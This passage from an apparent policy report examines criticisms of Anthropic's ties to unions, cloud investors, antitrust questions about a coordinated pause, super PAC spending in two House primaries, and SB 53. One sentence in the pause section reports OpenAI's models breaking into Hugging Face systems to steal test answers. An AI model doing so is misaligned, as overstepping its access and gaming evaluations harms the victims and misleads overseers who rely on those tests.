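It isn't clear that the union had to take the companies' money to get these agreements. Weingarten herself says the companies stalled for the first year of the partnership. Microsoft signed only after delegates voted to seek a ban on any provider that refused the standards, and days after New York City's schools restricted students' use of AI. The AFT linked the agreement to those restrictions in its announcement. The partnership may have made the negotiations easier, but the threat of losing access to schools was probably a stronger reason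 to sign.

Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, praised the unions for the Microsoft deal but criticized Congress for leaving action on AI to them, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026).

### Data centers and the building trades

Other unions have a much more direct interest in the AI companies' growth because data centers need electricians and pipefitters. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the unions of electrical workers and plumbers have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction.

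On the other side, National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the flight attendants' union support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt construction (Arria, 2026, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*). The Teamsters are separately fighting to keep a human safety operator in every robotaxi and self-driving truck.

In state legislatures, the AFL-CIO has sought limits on how employers and insurers use AI, including rules against surveillance of workers and against health care decisions without human oversight. These limits wouldn't stop anyone from building a data center, probably because the federation has members on both sides of that dispute. Shuler has attacked the AI race, but the federation has also partnered with Microsoft. In a December 2023 agreement, the company promised to share information about AI with unions, listen to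 workers when developing it, and stay neutral when affiliated unions tried to organize workers.

Electricians who want more data centers are openly pursuing their own members' interests, so it would be unfair to accuse the building trades of the kind of conflict of interest that the California teachers allege at the AFT. Their members' interests conflict with those of other unions' members. Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell, told Bomey that when one union loses, another might gain.

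A safety campaign can't win over labor as a whole by keeping its distance from Anthropic. The unions that back a moratorium might welcome that distance, but the electricians' and plumbers' unions have already chosen to work with Anthropic's largest competitor. They would care more about the campaign's position on construction.

### Whether the money changed the AFT's positions

The critics' best evidence is a letter that a school technology association sent to the Senate in January 2026, half a year after the AI companies had begun funding the academy. Cherkin and Champney report that the AFT and the National Education Association signed the letter, which defended the "carefully curated use of technology in schools." But four months later Weingarten called for sweeping limits on classroom screens, so if the money influenced the letter, the effect didn't last.

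The union's interest in working with technology companies also predates the academy. In June 2024, a committee of 67 AFT members concluded that schools had to "adapt and integrate" the technology, and the next month the union's convention endorsed a union "seat at the table." But Microsoft had been a partner since December 2023 and was paying for part of the union's AI work by August 2024, so no one can say what the AFT would have decided without Microsoft's involvement.

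There is much more evidence that the money did not buy friendlier policies. Since taking it, the AFT has:

- endorsed a tax on AI-driven profits;
- opposed putting AI tools in front of young children, who are future customers;
- complained about the use of creative work without consent, a practice that Anthropic defends in court.

On September 15, 2026, six days after the Microsoft agreement, Weingarten also asked financial regulators to investigate the AI industry's debts as a danger to her members' pensions (AFT, 2026). Money from AI companies had not stopped the union from challenging the industry.

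The labs' money has bought them the good name of a large union and its help in promoting the academy. Delegates made promoting the academy union policy. Anthropic has benefited from the association, and its head of beneficial deployments, Elizabeth Kelly, used the November announcement to talk about earning the trust of teachers and students.

The California federation was also concerned for locals trying to keep AI tools out of their own schools. A superintendent who wants to buy such a tool could point out that the teachers' own national union runs courses on using it. The money could plausibly do harm this way without changing national policy, but the federation gave no example of it happening. Locals should soon have some evidence either way, since Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year.

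The privacy agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic are due for renewal in 2028, which will be a harder test. The five-year funding runs until 2030, so the academy will be bargaining with Microsoft while still expecting its money. It has less money at stake with Anthropic, which gave very little. The AFT can also afford to end both partnerships, as it did with the Gates Foundation, but a small advocacy group that pays most of its staff with a lab's donation would find that much harder.

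## The anti-monopoly objection: ownership, cloud computing and rules that favor large firms

The anti-monopoly objection starts with Anthropic's reliance on Amazon and Google for much of its money and computing power. A campaign that treats the lab as an alternative to the big technology companies may strengthen two of them. Opponents of monopoly can also object to the policies Anthropic wants, because safety rules may burden small developers more than large ones, and an agreement among the leading labs to slow down could work like a cartel.

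### Amazon's and Google's stakes

The figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) come from Anthropic's final prospectus. When trading began in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares it bought alongside the public offering. At the offering price, the two stakes were together worth roughly $308 billion.

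Neither Google nor Amazon can vote its Anthropic shares, and a contract caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Converting all its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a cap that Amazon chose not to waive currently prevents this.

But Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes, because it also depends on them for computing and sales. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing. That averages more than $27 billion a year while both contracts run. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

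Many customers also buy Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms while selling their own competing models, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova.

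Anthropic admits much of this. It warned investors that its partners might favor their own computing needs, and that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." The most prominent anti-monopoly criticism of Anthropic itself probably comes from Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She told Axios that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

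The main reply is that Anthropic competes with its investors. Claude takes business from Gemini, and without outside money Google might have one fewer rival. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the guaranteed minimums for Amazon and Google make up less than a third. He noted that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it no longer badly needs cash from Amazon or Google, though it would have difficulty replacing their chips.

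The relationship can also turn hostile. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June led the government to order two of Anthropic's models offline. Amazon may have been right to raise the alarm, and the warning did little to protect its investment in Anthropic, but a company that sells rival models had still helped take Anthropic's off the market.

### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, under Khan, the FTC began studying three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had rights to consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). The cloud companies also received equity, some rights to revenue, and commitments from the labs to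 spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

Under such a commitment, Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon records both a sale and a more valuable stake. This isn't necessarily illegal, since Anthropic does get the computing. But a smaller cloud company that can't afford to invest billions in a lab has trouble winning the lab's business.

The staff worried that the partnerships could hurt competition by making computing and engineers harder for other developers to get, making it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, and giving the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two Republican commissioners dissented in part in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), and Ferguson became the agency's chair three days later. By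 August 2025, the law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed both investments in 2024 and did not open a full investigation of either. In September it decided that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's investment, because Anthropic's British revenue did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that British merger law covers. Defenders of Anthropic can fairly cite the Google decision as evidence of its independence, but the Amazon decision shows only that Anthropic was small in Britain at the time. In April 2024, the CMA had also warned about a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving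 the same few technology companies.

The US Justice Department came closer to breaking one of these ties. After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized online search, the department proposed making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

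This episode is more useful to a campaign than the size of the ownership stakes. Anthropic had a plausible argument about competition, but it opposed the kind of remedy that anti-monopoly groups want. A coalition that hopes to separate cloud companies from AI labs should expect Anthropic to oppose it, even if the two work well together on safety testing.

Regulators are still interested in Anthropic, but the FTC's latest inquiry concerns consumers and safety. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives on October 26, the day Anthropic filed to sell its shares.

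### What the stock listing changes

Almost all the money from the November offering went to Anthropic, which sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

Elizabeth Wilkins, president of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that studies corporate power, wrote in *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) that Anthropic's stock market listing reflected the "immense power" of "AI megacompanies." The institute's panel included Brian McGrail of Encode, an AI safety group that co-sponsored SB 53. A second panel, in *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), considered how a downturn in the industry could hurt people who own no AI shares. It included Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute. The Open Markets Institute's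 own statement for the People's AI Action Plan was about the industry in general.

Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation haven't changed, but it must now publish regular financial results and disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

The listing also makes the public-benefit duty easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce it only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offering price, which a union pension fund could easily hold.

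Winning would be much harder, because directors meet the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A novelist or contractor who owns no shares can't use this provision.

The change in incentives probably matters more. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep employees whose pay includes stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public-benefit duties. That would give executives a reason to show that those duties cost little. Mowshowitz thought the company had already done this in its filing by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

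He also pointed to Anthropic's business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Yet PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the filing came only weeks after Amodei published an essay urging slower development. These positions can be consistent, because a company that would suffer by slowing down alone can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. But Anthropic's investors now have a large stake in what that rule allows.

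### Compliance costs and small developers

Writing a safety plan, testing a model and hiring lawyers cost a company about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Large firms can therefore support rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging startups.

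Sacks is not an ally of the labor left, and this version of the objection comes mostly from technology investors and the right. Progressive opponents of monopoly generally want more regulation of AI, so they have less use for an argument that could be used against almost any rule. The objection still deserves an answer based on numbers.

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. Only large frontier developers must publish a full safety framework, and only they can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

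Suppose complying fully with the law costs $5 million a year. The first three companies below are invented, and Anthropic's revenue is its third-quarter figure multiplied by four.

| Developer | Annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations? | Cost of full compliance | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | $20 million | No | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Well-funded new lab | $50 million | Yes | 10% | Reports on new models and serious incidents, but no safety framework |
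| Medium-sized lab | $600 million | Yes | 0.8% | Everything |
| Anthropic | $67 billion | Yes | 0.007% | Everything |

The thresholds exempt the small startup, which would otherwise have a serious problem, and spare the new lab the most expensive duties. The medium-sized lab pays a share of its revenue more than 100 times larger than Anthropic's, but that share is still less than 1%.

Reaching the computing threshold of 10^26 operations is expensive. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much on training can probably also afford to report an accident, so the cost of computing is a far greater barrier to entry than SB 53.

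Amodei gave Sacks much the same answer, pointing to the $500 million exemption and to the many startups that buy Claude. Anthropic had earlier proposed a federal transparency rule that would also have exempted small developers. The accusation that Anthropic tried to burden startups is weak in the case of this law.

As chips get cheaper, more developers will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count also includes the original training when a company modifies an existing model, which could cause trouble for a startup that adapts another company's large model. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Mandatory outside testing, which Amodei also wants, would probably cost more than publishing documents, so the exemptions in a testing law would matter more.

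SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also includes a measure that addresses concerns about concentrated computing power. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and startups could use, though the legislature has to fund the cluster.

### Whether labs may agree to slow down

Antitrust law is a more direct problem when competitors want to agree to restrain themselves. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs sent a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

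Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no lab expected to slow down alone and lose ground to the others. Anthropic took this position in its prospectus. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises whether or not other labs did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In an analysis explaining this test, Lawfare called a coordinated pause a hard case. A pause would deliberately restrict output and suppress innovation, both of which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, lists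 among the harms that should concern regulators.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defense than it may seem. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should make that argument to Congress. Labs that agreed to stop training larger models would face the same difficulty if their only defense was that racing was unsafe. A narrow agreement that made their products more reliable, such as a common testing standard, would be easier to defend.

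In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on cooperation, and the uncertainty may already have limited it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and the International Center for Law & Economics cited a suggestion that antitrust concerns could discourage work on unreleased systems.

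But labs can cooperate when they want to. Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared information about Chinese companies that copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Because this protects their sales as well as national security, regulators have good reason to look closely at what else the labs discuss. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that even a well-intentioned alliance to protect vital software could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if large companies ran it without government oversight.

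Each lab can lawfully slow down on its own. Labs can also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961. If they want to cooperate in a limited way, they can first ask the Justice Department whether it would sue.

An agreed pause would be much safer legally if an act of Congress backed it. Encouragement from officials isn't enough, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense in a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies. Congress could order the slowdown itself, or exempt an agreement that a public agency approved and supervised. It did something similar in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gave companies a defense for cooperation that the government had approved. In 2020 the government used the act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

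According to Fortune (2026), the employees' letter asked for government involvement, and the labs want neutral rules that bind every company at once. That is closer to a law than to a private cartel, but a legal slowdown can still protect the leading labs. A limit on everyone's computing could keep them ahead for years, whereas smaller labs could catch up if only the most advanced ones had to wait. Anti-monopoly groups would have good reason to demand that any slowdown include an expiry date, public supervision and room for new companies.

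A campaign can join Anthropic in asking Congress for such a law without creating an antitrust problem. Helping the labs negotiate a private pause would be much riskier, and the campaign would be defending terms that the largest companies had chosen.

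## Election spending against candidates of the left

In early 2026 a super PAC linked to Anthropic spent about $1.6 million to help a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina survive a challenge from her left. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers in Democratic primaries, had supported the congresswoman's opponent. The group decided that the left should oppose every election committee tied to an AI company, including those that call for regulation.

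### From Anthropic to the super PACs

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's $20 million in February 2026. It has three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First sends money to both. Before Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its other donors, but the super PACs must name theirs. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the writer Molly White's database of technology money, lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and about $2.2 million from other Anthropic employees. Staff at Google and OpenAI also gave.

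Anthropic told Transformer, a publication on AI politics, that it had barred the nonprofit from using the company's own $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, published in April, corrected many news outlets' assumption that the money was paying for campaign advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors, and its February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) hadn't mentioned one. In July Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, including state and local ones.

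Critics who call Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC" are wrong about the company's money, which is restricted to public education. But the restriction achieves less than it seems to, because when Anthropic pays for education, other donors' money can go to elections. Tax rules also usually require a nonprofit of this kind to keep election work below half of its spending, so every $20 million that Anthropic puts into education leaves legal room for almost $20 million of election spending funded by other donors.

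### North Carolina's Fourth District

The district includes Durham and Chapel Hill and is so Democratic that the primary practically decides the seat. Valerie Foushee, the two-term incumbent, faced Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner she had beaten in 2022. Bernie Sanders and the AFL-CIO backed Allam, according to WHQR (2026).

Foushee mattered to AI companies because in December 2025 she had become one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which develops the party's AI policy. Public First's network was also running advertisements for Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest" in this.

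Jobs and Democracy began spending about ten days before the March 3 primary, with roughly $270,000, and had spent more than $1.5 million by February 26. Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

None of the advertisements mentioned AI. They presented Foushee as a fighter against President Trump and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, according to *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026). Usamah Andrabi is the communications director of Justice Democrats and not a neutral source, but the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that advertisements in Texas, where both of the main AI networks were spending, didn't mention AI either. One explanation is that an advertisement about AI safety would probably have won few votes, since AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey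 of more than 6,000 people. Still, the advertisements didn't tell viewers in Durham why a committee called Jobs and Democracy cared who represented them.

The candidates disagreed most clearly about data centers. A developer wanted to build a very large one near the town of Apex, in the district. Allam campaigned against it and supported Sanders's proposed national moratorium on new data centers, which also divides unions. Foushee opposed a national ban. She didn't support the Apex project either, but thought local leaders should decide. Justice Democrats' *Don’t let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026), a fundraising email, left this out and told supporters that she refused to join her constituents in opposing the project. It was not publicly known which technology company would use the site, so there was no evidence that Anthropic had a stake in it.

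Foushee won by about 1,200 votes. Unofficial results in the Carolina Journal gave her 49.18% to Allam's 48.22%. Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded, writing that the AI lobby had "just bought its first seat in Congress."

### Justice Democrats' argument

Andrabi compares AI companies to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily in Democratic primaries. He argues that both use committees with vague names and run advertisements that avoid the subject they care about. Each AI company says it is the good one, he argues, but all their money goes toward defeating candidates who promise to take on the industry, such as Allam and, in Illinois, Junaid Ahmed. He also points to the military's use of Claude. He concludes that the left should unite against all AI super PACs, support a moratorium on data centers and eventually nationalize the industry.

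This is an explicit call to reject one kind of partnership, election money, and it makes no exception for Anthropic. It doesn't address whether a campaign may accept the company's support for a bill.

The fundraising email has the best version of the argument, that Foushee can't be trusted to hold the industry accountable if it is paying to keep her in office. That would be a problem even if she had a perfect voting record. Foushee said contributions don't influence her work, which may be true, but nobody outside her office can check.

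Andrabi's claim that these lobbies elect "the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats" is a weaker part of the case. The Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed Foushee, and Dayen, who disliked the spending, called her voting record relatively reliable. After winning, she promised to regulate AI and to fight for Medicare for All and a Green New Deal. The money helped the candidate who demanded less on data centers, but she was not a conservative.

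The AI committees also disagree about regulation. Public First's main rival, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that preempts, or overrides, state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic described its gift to Public First Action as support for people who oppose preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anyone who considers preemption the most important question in AI policy can't treat these networks as the same lobby. Andrabi has a better point about data centers, because Anthropic needs them as much as OpenAI does.

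Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported in late June that groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million by their opponents. Defenders of Public First often describe it as the underdog, and it looked like one in fundraising. By spring Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and Meta had set aside $65 million for state races. Most of that money had not yet been spent.

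Allam also had substantial outside support. Four groups, including Justice Democrats, spent nearly $2 million for her, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, and Article One PAC, which Moore (2026), in *AIPAC Donor-Tied Group Drops Six Figures for Foushee*, connected to a billionaire donor to AIPAC, spent $600,000. Outside spending on the two sides was therefore roughly even, and before the AI money arrived, nearly all of it had been for Allam. Justice Democrats could reasonably answer that, unlike an AI company, a group of activists doesn't sell a product that the winner will regulate.

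The network's support for Republicans may give progressives a better reason to keep their distance. Republicans received $6.5 million of the $23.3 million in Citation Needed's tally, which appears to predate the general election. One recipient was Rhett Marques in Alabama, who later lost to Shomari Figures, a sitting Democrat. The network also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. A group that wants a bipartisan law has to help members of both parties, but a progressive organization doesn't have to join it.

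Some groups on the left have been more selective than Justice Democrats. A tracker from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, follows only Leading the Future's spending, according to Common Dreams. In April several advocacy organizations urged Democrats to reject that network's support. The focus on Leading the Future may amount to exempting Anthropic, or the groups may have picked the biggest target. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders wants Democrats to refuse all super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. Democrats could follow this simpler rule without deciding which lab is better.

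### New York's Twelfth District

The year's biggest election fight over AI was the June 23 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. Public First's network spent even more to support him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

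Bores came second. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. Lasher had a rich backer too, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who contributed $10 million.

The New York race is hard to fit into Justice Democrats' account. In North Carolina, the safety network spent against the candidate who wanted tougher action on data centers. In New York, it supported a legislator whom the rest of the industry was trying to punish for regulating it. Under Andrabi's rule, the left should have objected to both. That position is defensible on principle, but it would have meant opposing help for a politician who had done what the industry's critics ask politicians to do.

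Lasher's victory also suggests that a candidate can support AI regulation without a lab's help, at least with $10 million from somebody else.

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports give very different figures for both races, mostly because they count different groups or stopped counting on different days.

Spending for Foushee is usually reported as either $1.3 million or $1.6 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1.27 million for her under the Fourth District and another $337,778 under the Sixth, where she wasn't running. The total is $1.61 million, so the lower figure probably leaves out spending recorded under the wrong district.

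*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from election filings that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending by Public First alone at about $15 million.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $13.2 million | Public First's network, for Bores |
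| Stan | About $15 million | Attributed to Public First, for Bores |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | All groups favoring AI safety rules, for Bores |
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two main networks, for and against Bores |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | All AI groups, for and against Bores |

The $13.2 million figure is the most reliable for Public First, because it and Leading the Future's $8.1 million add up to exactly Sledge's total. The $19 million includes other groups, presumably including Larsen's. Stan's figure matches neither and may include some money from outside the network.

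### Did the money change votes?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of the spending in either race, so Allam's claim that AI money bought the seat is unproven. About 600 voters switching sides would have reversed the result, and $1.6 million of advertising could plausibly have persuaded that many, but in such a close race many other factors could have too.

The voting pattern weakly suggests that Jobs and Democracy's advertisements did not persuade many people. Foushee did far better than Allam in early and mail votes, while Allam surged among people who voted in person in Wake County, where the Apex data center would go, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). Early voting started before the advertisements did, so if they had persuaded many people, one might expect Foushee to have gained ground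 late. But early voters differ from other voters in many ways, and Allam's allies were also spending heavily at the end.

In New York, each side produced a poll in its own favor. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported in March that Bores was in first place with 20% in Public First Action's poll but had 11% in Leading the Future's. The two networks had spent only $2.55 million by then, and prediction markets already heavily favored Lasher. AI groups then spent about $24 million more, and Lasher won. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The attacks may have made him better known, although a candidate's support often rises during a campaign anyway.

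The general election results don't settle whether this spending works. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. But many of the losers were Republicans in a bad year for their party, and much of the money came from cryptocurrency groups. White also warned against trusting the networks' own win rates, which they raise by giving modest sums to near-certain winners.

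Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Public First wants them to know that it will support them if they regulate AI, and Leading the Future wants them to fear that it will oppose them if they do. A Democrat deciding whether to back a moratorium on data centers might notice that $1.6 million was spent on the race in the last ten days of Allam's campaign, and be more careful. The spending could have this effect even if the advertisements in Durham didn't change any votes, and the effect would be much harder to measure.

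## What lab-backed bills leave out or override

Labs can influence AI law by supplying its wording as well as by paying for election advertisements. Anthropic's proposals for legislation mainly concern catastrophes, such as biological weapons and models that escape human control. Critics on the left object that rules like these are easy for a lab to support because they leave out jobs, workplace surveillance, copyright and discrimination, where new rules would interfere with its business or its customers' business.

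If a bill leaves out jobs, legislators can still pass another that covers them. Preemption is a more serious threat because it can take away protections people already have. The best tests of the objection are California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and the federal bill that Anthropic drafted.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Every developer of a model above its computing threshold must:

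- publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who work on safety risks and report a danger.

The largest developers must also follow the safety plans they publish and explain any important change within 30 days. They have to summarize the risks from models they use internally and send those summaries to the state. They must also give safety employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

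The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hiring system that rejects 100,000 applicants because of their race falls outside that definition, as does a wave of layoffs. Even the book piracy that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion wouldn't count, because people chose to copy the books and no model acted on its own.

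The whistleblower rule is the closest SB 53 comes to labor law, but it covers only employees who deal with safety risks, so it doesn't protect contractors who rate Claude's answers.

SB 53 also required little new from Anthropic, which wrote in its endorsement that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." Making those practices compulsory has some value, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard of safety, so a lab can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

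### Who supported SB 53, and what changed

Two of SB 53's three co-sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work on AI safety. The third was the political arm of Economic Security California, an economic-justice group that campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. That group helped promote a bill that left out jobs but included the public computing cluster, CalCompute.

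In 2025, California's labor federation backed its own AI bill, SB 7. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later.

The contrast doesn't show that SB 53 caused SB 7 to fail, though it looks bad. Employers' groups led the opposition to SB 7 and would have opposed it even if SB 53 hadn't existed. A union could more reasonably complain that its allies on catastrophic risk didn't make SB 7 a priority.

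Shortly before Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, legislators removed a section that would have required outside audits. Anthropic therefore endorsed a weaker bill than the one legislators had been considering a few weeks earlier. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic demanded the cut, and the company has since called for mandatory audits.

### Blocking a model under the leaked draft

The federal draft that *Politico* published in October 2026 goes further than SB 53 in one respect, by giving the government a way to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the conditions are narrow. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury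 of more than 50 people, the same thresholds as in SB 53.

The Commerce Department has to petition a federal court for the order and prove its own case, separately from anything an outside evaluator has found. The court then decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to Hashim. It must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, noticed that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

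The evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

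Letting a company pick an auditor it likes is a serious weakness, well beyond AI safety. People in AI ethics have argued for years that such audits mean little. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed." But under its own draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules on evaluators.

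### Which state laws the draft would override

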